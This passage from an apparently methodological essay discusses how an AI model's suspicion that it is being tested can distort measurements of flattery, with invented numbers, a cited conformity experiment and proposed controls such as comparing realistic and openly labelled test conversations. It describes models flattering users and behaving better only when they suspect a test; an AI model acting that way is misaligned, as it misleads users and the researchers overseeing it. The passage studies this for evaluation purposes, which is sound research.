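Every intervention in the table could also change whether the assistant suspects a test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it flatters 60 percent of authors when it takes them to be real and 20 percent when it suspects an experiment. If it suspects an experiment in a share *r* of conversations, the measured rate is

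0.6(1 − *r*) + 0.2*r*

Suppose that telling the assistant to write a judgment first raises *r* from 0.25 to 0.75. Measured flattery then falls from 50 to 30 percent. The researcher might conclude that the instruction reduced flattery, although the assistant would flatter real authors as often as before.

A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. In Bose's experiment, naming Asch's study made one model conform to the group's wrong answers, perhaps because the model was producing the result it associated with the study.

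Recognizing a test could itself create a say-do gap. If the assistant gives ideal answers only when it suspects a test, it may do so for a questionnaire about honesty but not for a pasted business plan, which looks like ordinary use. What it says about its honesty will then conflict with its praise for the plan, and an observer could mistake this for fragmentation or insincerity. The conflict should shrink if the researcher collects both responses in ordinary-looking conversations, for instance by having the plan's author ask in passing whether the assistant tends to go easy on people.

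To check whether a model's suspicion of being tested explains an effect, a researcher could run each intervention once in realistic conversations and once with an open statement that the conversation is a test. If plainer words reduce flattery by a similar amount in both, suspicion is less likely to explain the effect. Removing obvious clues that the conversation is a test isn't enough, because she may not know what the model treats as a clue. She could also compare the results with records of real use, where users consent. Asking the assistant whether it suspected a test is less reliable, because the answer is another self-report.
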